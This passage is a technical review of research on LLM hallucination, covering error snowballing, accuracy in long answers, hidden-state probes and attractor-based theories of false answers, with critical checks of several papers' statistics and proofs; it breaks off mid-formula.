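Early mistakes seem to matter most, because the first step in long reasoning has the greatest effect on the conclusion, according to *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025). Fixing a single step may not be enough. Even when a local correction is accepted, that doesn't show that the final outcome has recovered, according to the survey *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026). Errors can also last across turns of a conversation. In the clinical tests of *MedBench v5* (2026), leaving out or delaying evidence had little effect on how often models introduced unsupported claims, but it made them more likely to keep and reuse the ones they had already made.

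### Whether one false claim makes the next likelier

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured snowballing in long factual answers from open models with reasoning turned off. A Claude model with web search checked each claim. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a false claim was 1.08 times as likely after a false claim as after a true one. The ratio rose with size, to 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model, and Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models snowball faster.

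The probabilities behind these ratios are less alarming, because the larger model does better after both true and false claims. After a true claim, the chance that the next one was false fell from 74% in the smallest model to 29% in the larger one. Multiplying by the ratios gives about 80% and 50% after a false claim. The smallest model's ratio also couldn't have exceeded 1.35, since 74% times 1.35 is 100%. This ceiling may explain part of the ratio's increase with model size.

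Chakrabarti repeated the analysis using only answers that contained both true and false claims, and the ratio stayed above 1. This restriction excludes topics on which a model gets everything wrong. But a single answer can still cover both well-known and obscure material, and errors would cluster in the obscure part even if no error caused another.

He also tried an intervention in which a stronger model scored the candidates for each next token. Where the two models' scores differed greatly, he changed the weaker model's probabilities so that the difference varied less between candidates while its average stayed the same. This reduced false claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. Applying it only between one false claim and the next prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims, so those errors were evidently avoidable. But the method brings in some of the stronger model's knowledge,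 because it makes tokens less likely if that model gives them an especially low probability. The result therefore doesn't show that the second error would have disappeared without the first.

### Why longer texts contain more errors

If errors spread, the later parts of a text should be less accurate. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, examined this in 500 biographies by Llama-2-70B. They split each one into individual facts, checked them, and looked for the point that best separates true facts from false ones. For a text with $N$ facts, their semantic drift score is

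$$\max_k \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{true facts among the first } k}{k} + \frac{\text{false facts among the rest}}{N-k}\right)$$

Here "drift" refers to the text's accuracy, not to hidden states. If the facts are true, true, true, false, false, true, the best split comes after the third. All the facts before the split are true and two-thirds of those after it are false, so the score is (1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. Llama-2-70B and GPT-4 both averaged 0.78.

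Choosing the best split in each text pushes that score up, so it is weaker evidence of a sharp break than it seems. Spataru and colleagues expect a text without such a break to score around 0.5. But a biography with 44 facts, 20 of them true, is close to this model's average. If its first fact is true, as "X is an American actor" usually would be, splitting right after it already gives a score of 0.78, whatever the order of the rest, assuming the score allows such an uneven split. Their test against shuffled facts is a better guide, and somewhat more than 40% of the biographies had a significantly high score in it.

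Even the best stopping point in each biography, chosen with knowledge of which facts are true, leaves some errors before it and many true facts after it. Stopping there raised accuracy from 45% to 82% but kept only 42% of the true facts, and the discarded text was still about 34% accurate. Without knowing which facts are true, a system can stop when repeated samples of a sentence become inconsistent. One version of this rule reached 65% accuracy and kept 58% of the true facts.

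Better models also become less accurate in longer biographies. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), accuracy was about 94.5% when researchers asked for 100 words, 92.2% for 200 and 90.5% for around 500.

Putting the best-known facts first would produce the same decline. Biographies usually open with nationality and occupation, which appear often in training data, and leave obscure details for later. The later facts would then be wrong more often even if the earlier ones had no influence on them. The three averages fit this explanation fairly well. If facts are evenly spread and the opening of a long biography is as accurate as a short one, the second hundred words are about 90% accurate and the next three hundred about 89%. Accuracy falls once and then stays nearly level. If errors kept producing more errors, it should keep falling. This rough calculation suggests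 that snowballing isn't needed to explain the decline.

Asking for a particular length can also change the content of a model's answer. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), a prompt asking for 256 tokens reduced the share of hallucinated answers from 83.6% to 12.3% in one instruction-tuned model and from 72.8% to 14.8% in another. The share barely changed in a base model that didn't follow the instruction. Lacking an answer may also make a model write more. Hallucinated responses in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) were longer on average, and checking length alone often detected them as well as more sophisticated methods did.

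*Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that errors in long summaries concentrate in the last part. Obscure facts are a less obvious explanation here, because the document being summarized supplies all the facts. One possible reason is that a growing share of the model's attention goes to its own text, which the Lookback Lens detector uses as a warning sign.

Asking for the same facts in a different order could show whether the model simply states the best-known facts first. If so, accuracy would depend on the fact and not its position. Another experiment could correct each error before the model continues, and more accurate later facts would suggest that errors had been spreading. Spataru and colleagues tried something similar by calling an external question-answering tool to steer the model back to correct facts. Accuracy barely changed, at 43.9% with one call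 and 44.6% without, though the tool may not have supplied useful answers.

### Which tokens carry the signal

In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the answer is right. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) call such words exact answer tokens in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, meaning tokens that, if changed, would change whether the answer is correct. Earlier probes usually read the last token of the response or of the prompt. Orgad and colleagues trained linear probes at many positions in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on ten datasets. A language model located the answer within each response. The table gives AUROCs for three datasets: trivia, pronoun questions that test for gender bias, and mathematics.

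| Model and dataset | End of question | Last generated token | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral-7B, Math | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B, Winobias | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B, Math | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The signal is strong right after the prompt, weakens as the model writes, and peaks at the exact answer. Reading the wrong token can therefore make a model seem to have less information about its errors than it does. A detector also has to find the answer, which is harder in a paragraph with twenty claims. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) also trains the detector to choose which tokens to read. Orgad and colleagues' probes often failed when applied to a different kind of task.

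A false answer often spans several tokens, some easier to detect than others. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) recomputed the output probabilities for RAGTruth responses from three Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B. They compared tokens at each position in marked false passages with tokens outside those passages. Entropy detected the first false token with an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens, every measure they tried scored only slightly above chance (0.5). The typical false passage was six to eight tokens long, so output probabilities missed most of it. The first token was also much easier to detect in some responses than in others.

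The Prague example shows why. When the two candidates have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy is 0.61. Once "Prague" is in the text, the model gives the false detail that follows a probability of 0.95, and the entropy is only 0.20 if a single alternative has the rest. The entropy at the first step would have been 0.61 even if the model had sampled "Vienna", so it shows that the choice was risky, but not whether it was wrong.

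The same pattern appears between whole claims. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy was about 30% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. The follow-up claims outnumbered the first ones by nearly four to one in his data.

### Flagging invented names during generation

Hidden states may still carry a signal when the output probabilities look confident. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity in long responses and labelled it as supported or not. For token $i$, the linear probe turns the hidden state $h_i$ from a layer near the end of the model into a probability:

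$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, since the final digits may be the only wrong part of a phrase such as "born in 2002". Training gradually puts more weight on this highest score, so the probe doesn't have to flag the harmless words around an error.

A second version also trains small additions to the model's weights, known as LoRA adapters. The table gives results for Llama-3.3-70B on LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed factual answers. Recall is the share of invented entities the probe detects when it wrongly flags 10% of the supported ones.

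| Method | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 0.72 |

In a response with 100 supported entities and 20 invented ones, the best probe would catch about 14 of the invented ones and wrongly flag 10 supported ones. The labels also contain errors: a human annotator agreed with them on 42 of 50 entities. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling method found 80.6% of them but wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities. The probe can also miss a false link between two real entities, such as a real scientist credited with someone else's discovery.

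Because the score is available at every token, a system can stop generation before the model builds on a false name. Obeso and colleagues tried this on the short factual questions of SimpleQA, replacing the answer with a statement that the model didn't know whenever a token's score passed a threshold. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. Errors have few tokens in which to spread in such short answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether stopping early prevents snowballing.

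### What the model's state contains before the first token

Some errors can be predicted before the model writes anything. In the table above, the end-of-question probes of Orgad and colleagues had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.82. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that, on 444 programming tasks, the hidden state at the last prompt token also predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests. Prompt length alone predicted success better than chance, so the study also tested the probe after removing each hidden-state coordinate's linear dependence on length.

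Such a probe may only be detecting hard questions. *HARISSA* (2026) compared its probes with a classifier that was given only the text of the question. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.74 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but only 0.53 on medical exam questions. Success on the medical questions depends more on whether the particular model has learned the fact. The hidden state may indicate this, but the question's wording doesn't.

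When the model samples its answer, the state before the first token also can't show which runs will go wrong. In the Prague example, this state is the same whether a run produces "Vienna" or "Prague", so even a perfect probe could only give the 30% risk of an error. Any signal that separates the runs has to appear during generation.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) looked for an early signal of whether an answer would be right, using a model that passes each token through the same layers several times. Among 412 responses that hadn't stated an answer within 48 tokens, a probe predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758. This figure is imprecise because only 45 of the responses were wrong, and surface features did about as well across different questions. But some signal remained when comparing two answers to the same question,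 where the question's difficulty can't explain the difference. Researchers can test more directly when right and wrong answers diverge by sampling one prompt many times and patching hidden states between the runs.

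## Are false answers attractors?

Once a model has written that the chemist was born in Prague, the false birthplace shapes what follows. The error may persist simply because nothing corrects it, like a marble that stays where it was pushed on a flat table. The false answer may instead be an attractor, which means the model returns to it after a disturbance, like a marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl. The difference matters because a model with such an attractor would undo small corrections.

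### What an attractor requires

To show that a false answer is an attractor, researchers have to define the state, give the rule that turns one state into the next, and show that nearby states return after a disturbance. Suppose they disturb a run slightly and measure its distance $d_t$ from an undisturbed copy. For small disturbances, the distance changes by a roughly constant factor at each step:

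$$d_{t+1} \approx \lambda\, d_t$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.8, only about a tenth of the disturbance is left after ten steps. If $\lambda$ is 1, the disturbance stays the same size, and if $\lambda$ is 1.2, it grows about sixfold. A false answer can persist in the first two cases, but it is an attractor only in the first.

A disturbance to the stored keys and values can't die out, so a claim about attractors has to concern a smaller state, such as one layer's newest hidden state or the next-token probabilities. But a smaller state may not be enough to determine what happens next, because two runs can have the same hidden state at one layer but different earlier text, and attention to that text can then make them diverge.

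### One prompt with two outcomes

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) presents the most direct experimental case. It compares true and false answers to the same prompt, so the differences between them can't come from one question being harder than another. Akarlar gave 61 prompts to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 28 layers, and sampled 20 continuations of each at a temperature of 0.7. A program sorted the continuations into true, false and unclear by searching for expected words. For 27 prompts, at least two continuations were true and at least two were false. For example, "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" had 3 true continuations (Naypyidaw) and 17 false ones (such as Yangon).

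Prompts with a false premise, such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe", split most often. Twelve of the 14 did, according to the counts for each prompt. The paper's summary table lists 13, but that would bring the total to 28.

Akarlar then copied hidden states between true and false runs, using eight of the prompts that split. Each patch replaced the newest token's state at one layer, usually just after the model had read its first generated token (step 1). Every condition had 24 trials, three for each prompt. Copying a state from a false run into a true run made the answer false in up to 87.5% of trials, at layer 20, while the reverse patch corrected the answer in at most 33.3%, at layer 24. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16.0%.

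Akarlar concludes that false answers lie in a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave. Two further results seem to support this. Patching four steps in a row repaired more runs than patching one. In preliminary experiments, removing a direction associated with hallucination from the hidden states didn't prevent false answers, because the signal reappeared within two or three steps.

### The first token and what follows it

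True and false runs have identical output probabilities before the first token, because the same prompt always gives the same probabilities. Akarlar treats this as a check on the method. In 23 of 25 prompts, the probabilities differ sharply right after the first token. This is also unsurprising, because once one run contains "Yang" and another "Nay", the model is predicting the next token from different inputs. Two true answers that began with different words would diverge too.

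By the fifth step, the average hidden states of the two groups are more than 50 standard deviations apart. That number is large partly because the distance adds up differences over 1,536 coordinates. If the standard deviation is the typical one for a single coordinate, two random groups of six runs from the same population would be about 23 apart, because $\sqrt{1536 \times 2/6} \approx 22.6$. The distance between groups also doesn't show whether false answers are attractors. If false runs were falling into a basin, they should get closer to each other, which the experiment didn't measure.

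The Myanmar example shows another difficulty. In the false run, the model answers "Yangon" and then adds that it is the largest city in Myanmar, which is true. The only error is the city's name, and the model doesn't need to be in a special state for falsehoods to produce the text that follows.

### How firm the patching rates are

The same patch, at layer 20 and step 1, appears in four parts of the study with different results.

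| Comparison | Repaired runs, out of 24 | Spoiled runs, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Between layers | 5 (20.8%) | 21 (87.5%) |
| Between steps | 7 (29.2%) | 14 to 16 (58% to 67%) |
| Between window lengths | 3 (12.5%) | 14 (58.3%) |
| With controls | 8 (33.3%) | not tested |

With so few trials, chance could produce the spread in the repair column. But Akarlar tests only the highest of these figures against plain resampling, and gets a $p$ value of 0.025. Plain resampling gave a true answer in 5 of 48 trials (10.4%). If the four results are separate repeats of one condition, they can be pooled into 23 repairs in 96 trials (24%), and the same test gives a $p$ value of about 0.07. The lowest figure, 12.5%, is no better than the result of patching in a state from an unrelated prompt.

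The peaks are just as uncertain. If every layer had a true repair rate of 16%, the highest rate among the 28 layers would still reach 33.3% more than half the time. Likewise, if every layer had a true spoiling rate of 68.5%, the highest would reach 87.5% more than half the time. In both directions, the rates vary between layers by about as much as chance would produce, so the data don't justify singling out layers 20 and 24. Akarlar acknowledges that the analysis doesn't correct for testing 28 layers and recommends at least 100 trials per condition, with the layers chosen in advance.

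The gap between the two averages is too large to be chance, but it may only reflect how often the model is wrong on these prompts. If a patch just interrupted a run and the model carried on as if it had started again from the prompt, about 10% of runs would turn out true, as with plain resampling. About 13% of the original samples from the 27 prompts were unclear, and if that share also applied here, the remaining 77% would be false. A patch that carried no information would therefore "repair" about 10% of false runs and "spoil" about 77% of true ones, which is close to the measured averages of 16.0% and 68.5%.

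A control for the spoiling direction could rule this out, but Akarlar didn't run one. Unrelated states and states from other false runs were put only into false runs. The corresponding tests would put an unrelated state, or a state from another true run, into a true run. If those patches also spoiled about two thirds of the runs, the effect would not be specific to false states.

The resampling rate is puzzlingly low. In the original samples, 32.4% of continuations across the 27 prompts were true, about the same as the best repair rate. Even the eight prompts with the fewest true continuations averaged 16.3%. Either the eight prompts in the patching experiment, which Akarlar doesn't name, were among those the model gets wrong most often, or the baseline differed in some other way from the original sampling.

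### The wrong word stays in the text

In a repair trial, the patch changes a hidden state, but the text still contains the wrong first token. How to interpret the result depends on how the code generates the rest of the text. If it recomputes the whole text at every step, the patch influences only one new token, and the model then processes "Yang" again without the patch. A low repair rate would then be expected, and patching four steps would help simply because it influences four tokens.

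If the code instead keeps the patched state in storage, a basin can't easily explain why a patch at layer 0 repaired only 25% of false runs. At step 1, the two runs have read the same prompt and differ in only one token. The patch overwrites nearly all of that difference for the layers above, which moves almost the entire state to the true run's side, so the run should continue much like a true one.

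The right word also stays in the text when a patch spoils a true run, so leftover words alone don't explain the asymmetry. The window test shows little asymmetry. Extending the patch from one step to four repaired five more runs out of 24 and spoiled four more, which contradicts the idea that only repair benefits from a longer patch.

The failed steering experiment comes closest to testing whether a disturbed state returns to where it was. Akarlar found a direction that separated true from false runs with about 80% accuracy, removed it, and saw the signal come back. Pushing the states along the direction didn't reliably change the output either. Akarlar's explanation is that the basin has a curved boundary, which a push in one direction can't cross. A simpler explanation is that the false words were still in the text, so attention could read them again and restore the signal. A direction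 can also distinguish true from false runs without affecting the answer. Removing a matching signal from true runs would show whether it comes back just as fast, but Akarlar doesn't report this comparison or the number of trials in these experiments.

### A signal in the prompt

Akarlar also tested whether the basin is already set before the model writes anything. At layer 15, a linear probe on the last prompt token's hidden state predicted each prompt's hallucination rate with a correlation of 0.776. Clustering the same states gave five groups. Akarlar calls one of them a "saddle", a region on the border between basins, because nearly every prompt in it led to both true and false answers.

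The probe may have learned little more than the type of prompt. The correlation was −0.05 within the 22 prompts about invented things and −0.20 within the false-premise prompts. It was 0.45 for factual questions, but with only 14 prompts this was not significant ($p = 0.066$). In the published counts, predicting each prompt's rate from the average of the other prompts in its category gives a correlation of 0.84, which is better than the probe.

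The correlation was already 0.62 at layer 0, where the model has done almost no processing. The "saddle" cluster consists of 13 of the 14 false-premise prompts, many of which have similar grammar ("Since the…", or a name followed by a false description). These prompts produce mixed answers, but their hidden states could cluster because of their wording.

### A theorem about trapped states

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, treat layers as the steps and the hidden state at each layer as the state. They average the hidden states at layer $\ell$ over about 1,000 uninformative prompts, such as "The" or "Hello", to get a reference state $\mu^{(\ell)}$. A hallucination basin is a ball of radius $r$ around this reference state. They propose that a state that falls into the ball loses the details of the question, and the model then writes something fluent but unrelated to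 the facts.

Layer $\ell$, written $f_\ell$, is radially contractive if it brings every state in the ball closer to the next reference state:

$$\|f_\ell(h) - \mu^{(\ell+1)}\| \leq \alpha\,\|h - \mu^{(\ell)}\|, \qquad \alpha < 1$$

Under the trapping theorem, a state that enters the ball ends up within $\alpha^k r$ of the reference state if the next $k$ layers are all contractive. The proof applies the inequality once per layer. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and a radius of 10, a trapped state is within 3.3 of the reference state after five layers.

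This is correct, but the assumption does all the work, because a theorem that starts from contraction can't show that real layers contract. Cherukuri and Varshney try to derive the contraction in a second theorem. They assume that attention spreads almost evenly over the tokens and so brings in little specific information. They then bound the contraction factor by

$$\alpha_\ell = L_N\,(1 + L_A + L_F)$$

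Here $L_N$, $L_A$ and $L_F$ are the largest factors by which normalisation, attention and the feed-forward layer can stretch the difference between two states. The 1 accounts for each layer adding its output to the existing state. The proof assumes that $L_N$ is below 1, but this doesn't justify its conclusion that a suitable radius makes $\alpha_\ell$ less than 1 as well. With $L_N = 0.9$ and $L_A = L_F = 0.2$, $\alpha_\ell$ is 1.26. A smaller radius may not help, because the stretching factors don't generally shrink to zero near the centre of the ball.

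The proof also assumes that each layer normalises the sum of the old state and its own output. The Llama and Qwen models in the experiments instead normalise the inputs to attention and feed-forward layers, so the old state passes to the next layer unscaled. The layer's output would then have to cancel part of the old state to bring states together.

Another step is plainly wrong. According to a lemma, if true states are on average at least $\rho$ from the centre, the chance of finding one within distance $r$ is at most $r/\rho$. Suppose half of the true states are at the centre and the other half are 20 away, so the average distance is 10. By the lemma, at most 10% of them should be within a distance of 1, but half of them are.

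False answers usually fit the question, such as when a model asked for a capital names the wrong city. This is also a conceptual problem for the attractor account, because states inside the basin are supposed to give the same output whatever the question was. A model trapped in a state that no longer held information about the question would be more likely to produce something generic.

### Where theory and measurements disagree

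Cherukuri and Varshney predict that the shape of a basin depends on how many valid answers a task has. In their notation $|A|$ is this number, and $C$ is a constant for each model. They claim that

$$\frac{\text{variance of true states}}{\text{variance of false states}} \geq C \log_2(|A| + 1)$$

So the lower limit on the ratio rises with the number of valid answers, but the measured ratio falls. In Llama-3.2-1B, the measured ratio is 4.55 and 10.00 on two sets of questions with one right answer, and 1.45 on summaries, which can take endlessly many valid forms.

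The inequality could still hold if $C$ were very small. With a million valid summaries, the measured value of 1.45 requires $C$ to be at most 0.073. But then the ratio for single-answer questions only has to be at least 0.073, which is too weak a bound to be informative. If the number of valid summaries is unlimited, as in the paper's definition, no positive $C$ works. The paper nevertheless says that the table confirms the theorem.

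The detection results don't fit the theory well either. It predicts that true and false states separate on questions with a single answer and overlap on TruthfulQA, where several misconceptions compete. The table gives the AUROC of a detector that compares a state's distance to the average true state with its distance to the average false state.

| Model | HaluEval questions | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
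| Gemma-2-2B | 0.727 | 0.607 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.983 | 0.741 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.986 | 0.771 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.984 | 0.738 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.571 | 0.944 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.704 | 0.939 |

The four smaller models show the predicted pattern, but the two larger ones reverse it. Those two were tested on only 1,000 examples per dataset, though the reversal is far larger than the reported uncertainty for Llama-3.1-8B. FEVER, a set of claims to label as true or false, is also a single-answer task under the theory, and its AUROC is between 0.515 and 0.728.

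On MuSiQue, the detector reaches an AUROC of 1.000 at layer 1 or 3 in three models. That is too early for the model to have combined the facts these questions require, so the detector is very unlikely to be detecting the model's judgement. It is more plausibly picking up a surface difference between the two groups of texts. The published template for MuSiQue puts supporting paragraphs first, then the question and a ready-made answer, and the settings truncate all inputs to 512 tokens, which could remove the answer from long inputs.

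The template for HaluEval questions also has a slot for a ready-made answer. If the experiment filled in the template as printed, the hidden states come from a model processing a false answer written by ChatGPT, and the answer's wording or length could reveal that it is false.

More fundamentally, the theory's centre is the average state for uninformative prompts, but the detector in these experiments uses the average state for false answers. Cherukuri and Varshney don't show that these two averages are close together. A high AUROC then only means that true and false states lie in different places, which can happen without any state moving towards either group.

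The same applies to the multiple basins they describe for TruthfulQA. They cluster the false states and assign each one to its nearest cluster centre. This procedure divides any set of points into regions, whether or not anything attracts the points.

### An intervention scored by a classifier

To test for cause and effect, Cherukuri and Varshney moved true states towards the centre of the false ones:

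$$h_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{true}} + \alpha\,\mu_{\text{false}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the distance moved toward the average false state, not the contraction factor. The reported probability of hallucination rises with $\alpha$, but this probability comes from a classifier trained to separate true from false states. At $\alpha = 1$ the state is the average false state, so any working classifier should label it false. The same would happen with any two separable groups of vectors, even ones unrelated to language.

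The appendix describes a more serious version of the experiment, which adds the direction during generation so that it affects all later computation. This could have changed the text, and the model did generate new text for five prompts, but the reported outcome is still the same classifier's score on the last token's hidden state. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, adding a vector $v$ to the state changes the score by $w \cdot v$, so a push along the direction that separates the groups raises the score almost automatically. Random directions change the score much less, so they are a weak control. The experiment shows that the push survives the model's later layers to some extent, but not that the model wrote more false statements.

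The paper's claim that its steering method reduces hallucination has the same weakness, because all the hallucination probabilities come from this classifier, according to the paper's settings. A further experiment with Llama-3.2-1B recorded how often runs entered and left the basin. This is a more direct test of whether false answers are attractors, but a run can also stay in a region because nothing moves it out. The experiment also followed runs across decoding steps, whereas the theorem concerns layers.

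### Hallucination as a change of phase

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, borrow a different idea from physics. Using a sparse autoencoder for each hidden state $x$, they define its "potential energy" as the squared distance between its feature activations $a(x)$ and the average for true answers:

$$E(x) = \|a(x) - \mu_{\text{true}}\|^2$$

In Gemma-2-9B, the average energy of false answers is only slightly higher than that of true answers through layer 22. The gap then grows from 5,862 at layer 23 to 121,245 at layer 35 and stays high until the last layer. Chen and colleagues call this growth a phase transition, in which a false answer moves from a "truth attractor" to a persistent high-energy state.

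A 20.7-fold increase over twelve layers is growth of about 29% per layer, which is fast but gradual. Part of it could come from scale. If the feature activations simply became 4.5 times as large, all squared distances would grow by a factor of about 20. The gap can also grow for reasons unrelated to a transition, because it equals

$$\text{variance}_{\text{false}} - \text{variance}_{\text{true}} + \|\mu_{\text{false}} - \mu_{\text{true}}\|^2$$

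It would rise if the false answers just became more varied.

The word "energy" is also misleading. In physics, a potential determines the force on an object, so a marble rolls towards lower energy. Here, the energy is lowest at the average true state, but in the data the hidden states of false answers move further away from it. If they moved towards lower energy, false answers would correct themselves. Chen and colleagues place the attractor at the truth, while Cherukuri and Varshney place it at the hallucination. Neither paper's main text reports disturbing a hidden state and checking where it goes.

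HalluSAE is more useful as a detector. It picks 100 features that raise the score of the wrong answer relative to the right one and trains a probe on them. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.929 on HaluEval and 0.804 on TriviaQA, which wasn't in its training data. On TriviaQA, features from all layers reached 0.79 and features from thirteen random layers reached 0.76. The choice of layers therefore helps a little, but such a small gain is weak evidence for a phase transition.

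### Predicting the next embedding

Unlike the other studies, *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (Wilson and Akrout, 2026) fits an explicit update rule. Wilson and Akrout feed finished answers into a separate embedding model, which turns each token into a vector $y_k$. They add products of some of its coordinates to form a longer vector $z_k$, then fit two matrices that predict the next vector, $A_c$ from correct answers and $A_h$ from hallucinated ones. The extra coordinates follow from Koopman theory, which describes a nonlinear system by a linear rule acting on many functions of its state.

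To check a new answer, they compare the two prediction errors at each token:

$$\Delta_k = \|y_{k+1} - A_h z_k\| - \|y_{k+1} - A_c z_k\|$$

This leaves out the step that selects the original coordinates from the prediction. If the hallucination model's prediction is off by 2.0 and the correct model's by 2.5, the difference is −0.5, which counts towards classifying the answer as a hallucination. The method combines the errors over the whole answer.

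On HaluEval summaries, the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on correct and hallucinated texts) was between 80.1% and 99.3%, depending on the embedding model. On FELM, a set of answers on subjects such as science and mathematics, it was between 63.5% and 68.4%. These figures use the threshold that gave the best result. Cherukuri and Varshney's hidden-state detector had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68 on HaluEval summaries. The embedding method uses only the finished text, so its much better result on these summaries is probably due to differences in how ChatGPT wrote the false ones.

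Matrices fitted with one embedding model rarely worked with another. On HaluEval, those fitted with Llama-3 embeddings scored between 50.9% and 52.0% with the other four models, and the best result for any transfer was 63.0%. Wilson and Akrout see the better transfers as a sign of universal properties, since even reordering the coordinates would normally ruin the predictions. But most results are close to 50%, the level of guessing.

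The fitted rule also doesn't describe how the original model produced the text. The Llama-3 embeddings, for instance, use both earlier and later words, so $y_k$ already contains information about the token it is supposed to predict. The matrices could still provide evidence about attraction, because eigenvalues with a magnitude below 1 mean that differences shrink. However, a linear fit to random noise also gives small eigenvalues, so researchers would need to compare the matrices' eigenvalues with those from shuffled text.

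### Persistence without a pull

In Krishnamurthy's autoregressive formulation, an error can persist without a basin of attraction because the network passes it on mostly unchanged. He bases this on the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the input changes the output. Its singular values are the factors by which it scales changes in different directions, and he argues that they are close to 1 in the directions that carry meaning.

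Small differences in these factors would compound across layers. Over 30 layers, a factor of 0.9 leaves about 4% of a disturbance, while a factor of 1.1 makes it 17 times as large. Krishnamurthy doesn't measure the factors, and his argument covers small changes, while replacing one city with another may be a large change. Still, the account needs fewer assumptions than the attractor papers and explains most of the same observations, including why errors last and why a single patch often fails. It is also consistent with the effect of retrieving a document, which changes the text that all later predictions depend on.

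### Measurements that could establish an attractor

The two accounts differ in what should happen after a small disturbance. To test them, researchers could add a small random vector to one hidden state in a false run, then feed the same later tokens to the disturbed and undisturbed copies. If the distance between the copies shrinks at every step, the false run attracts nearby states. If the distance stays the same, the error merely persists. Repeating this with larger disturbances would show how wide the basin of attraction is. Sampling freely after the disturbance would show whether the model also returns to the false answer when it generates its own tokens.

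They would have to do the same with true runs. A model that keeps to its subject will probably recover from small disturbances whatever it is writing about, so equal recovery would mean that fluent text is stable, not that false text is especially stable. Another test is to start from many different states, for example after different wrong birthplaces or with different wordings, and check whether the runs converge.

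Researchers would also need to separate the effect of the words from that of the hidden states. In one condition, they would replace "Yangon" with "Naypyidaw" in the text but keep the false run's later hidden states. In another, they would keep "Yangon" but use hidden states from the true run. If the answer follows the words in both cases, the error persists through the text the model has written, and a basin in the hidden states isn't needed to explain it.

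Testing the asymmetry between spoiling and repair requires prompts that the model gets right about as often as it gets wrong. Akarlar's Amazon prompt is a good candidate, with exactly ten true and ten false continuations. If unequal base rates caused the original result, patches should repair and spoil runs about equally often on such prompts. If the false basin is easier to enter than to leave, patches would still spoil more runs than they repair.

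## Does the movement of hidden states reveal more than one snapshot?

Even if false answers aren't attractors, the path hidden states take could help detect them. The usual probe reads one layer's hidden state at one token. Several newer detectors instead use the change from layer to layer, or the variation from token to token. The extra complexity is worthwhile only if these detectors catch false answers that a well-tuned probe on a single state would miss.

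### Reading a single state

A linear probe, like the one that flags invented names, turns a single hidden state $h$ into an estimated probability of error, $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$. Researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to labelled examples. With about 4,000 weights and often only a few thousand examples, the fit can pick up patterns that exist only by chance. L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, limits this overfitting.

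An early detector of this kind, from Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), used a small neural network in place of the weighted sum. *INSIDE* (2024) compared several answers instead. Its method samples $K$ answers to the same question, takes one hidden state from each, and calculates how widely these vectors spread. The result, called the EigenScore, is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of their covariance matrix, with a small constant added to keep them above zero:

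$$\text{EigenScore} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

The score is low when the answers agree in meaning, because their vectors lie close together, and high when the model gives a different answer each time.

Both methods have simpler successors. Orgad et al. and Obeso et al. used linear probes instead of a neural network. Semantic entropy probes predict from one hidden state how much sampled answers would disagree, so they need samples only for training.

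### Scoring each layer's update

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, use what each layer adds to the hidden state instead of the state itself. For token $i$ at layer $l$, the update is

$$\Delta x_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} - x_i^{(l-1)}$$

This is the sum of the attention output and the feed-forward output. To estimate which of the two dominates, they check whether the update points towards the tokens that attention was reading. For each token $j$ in the context, they calculate how far the update extends in the direction of that token's hidden state:

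$$p_{ij} = \frac{\Delta x_i^{(l)} \cdot x_j^{(l)}}{\|x_j^{(l)}\|}$$

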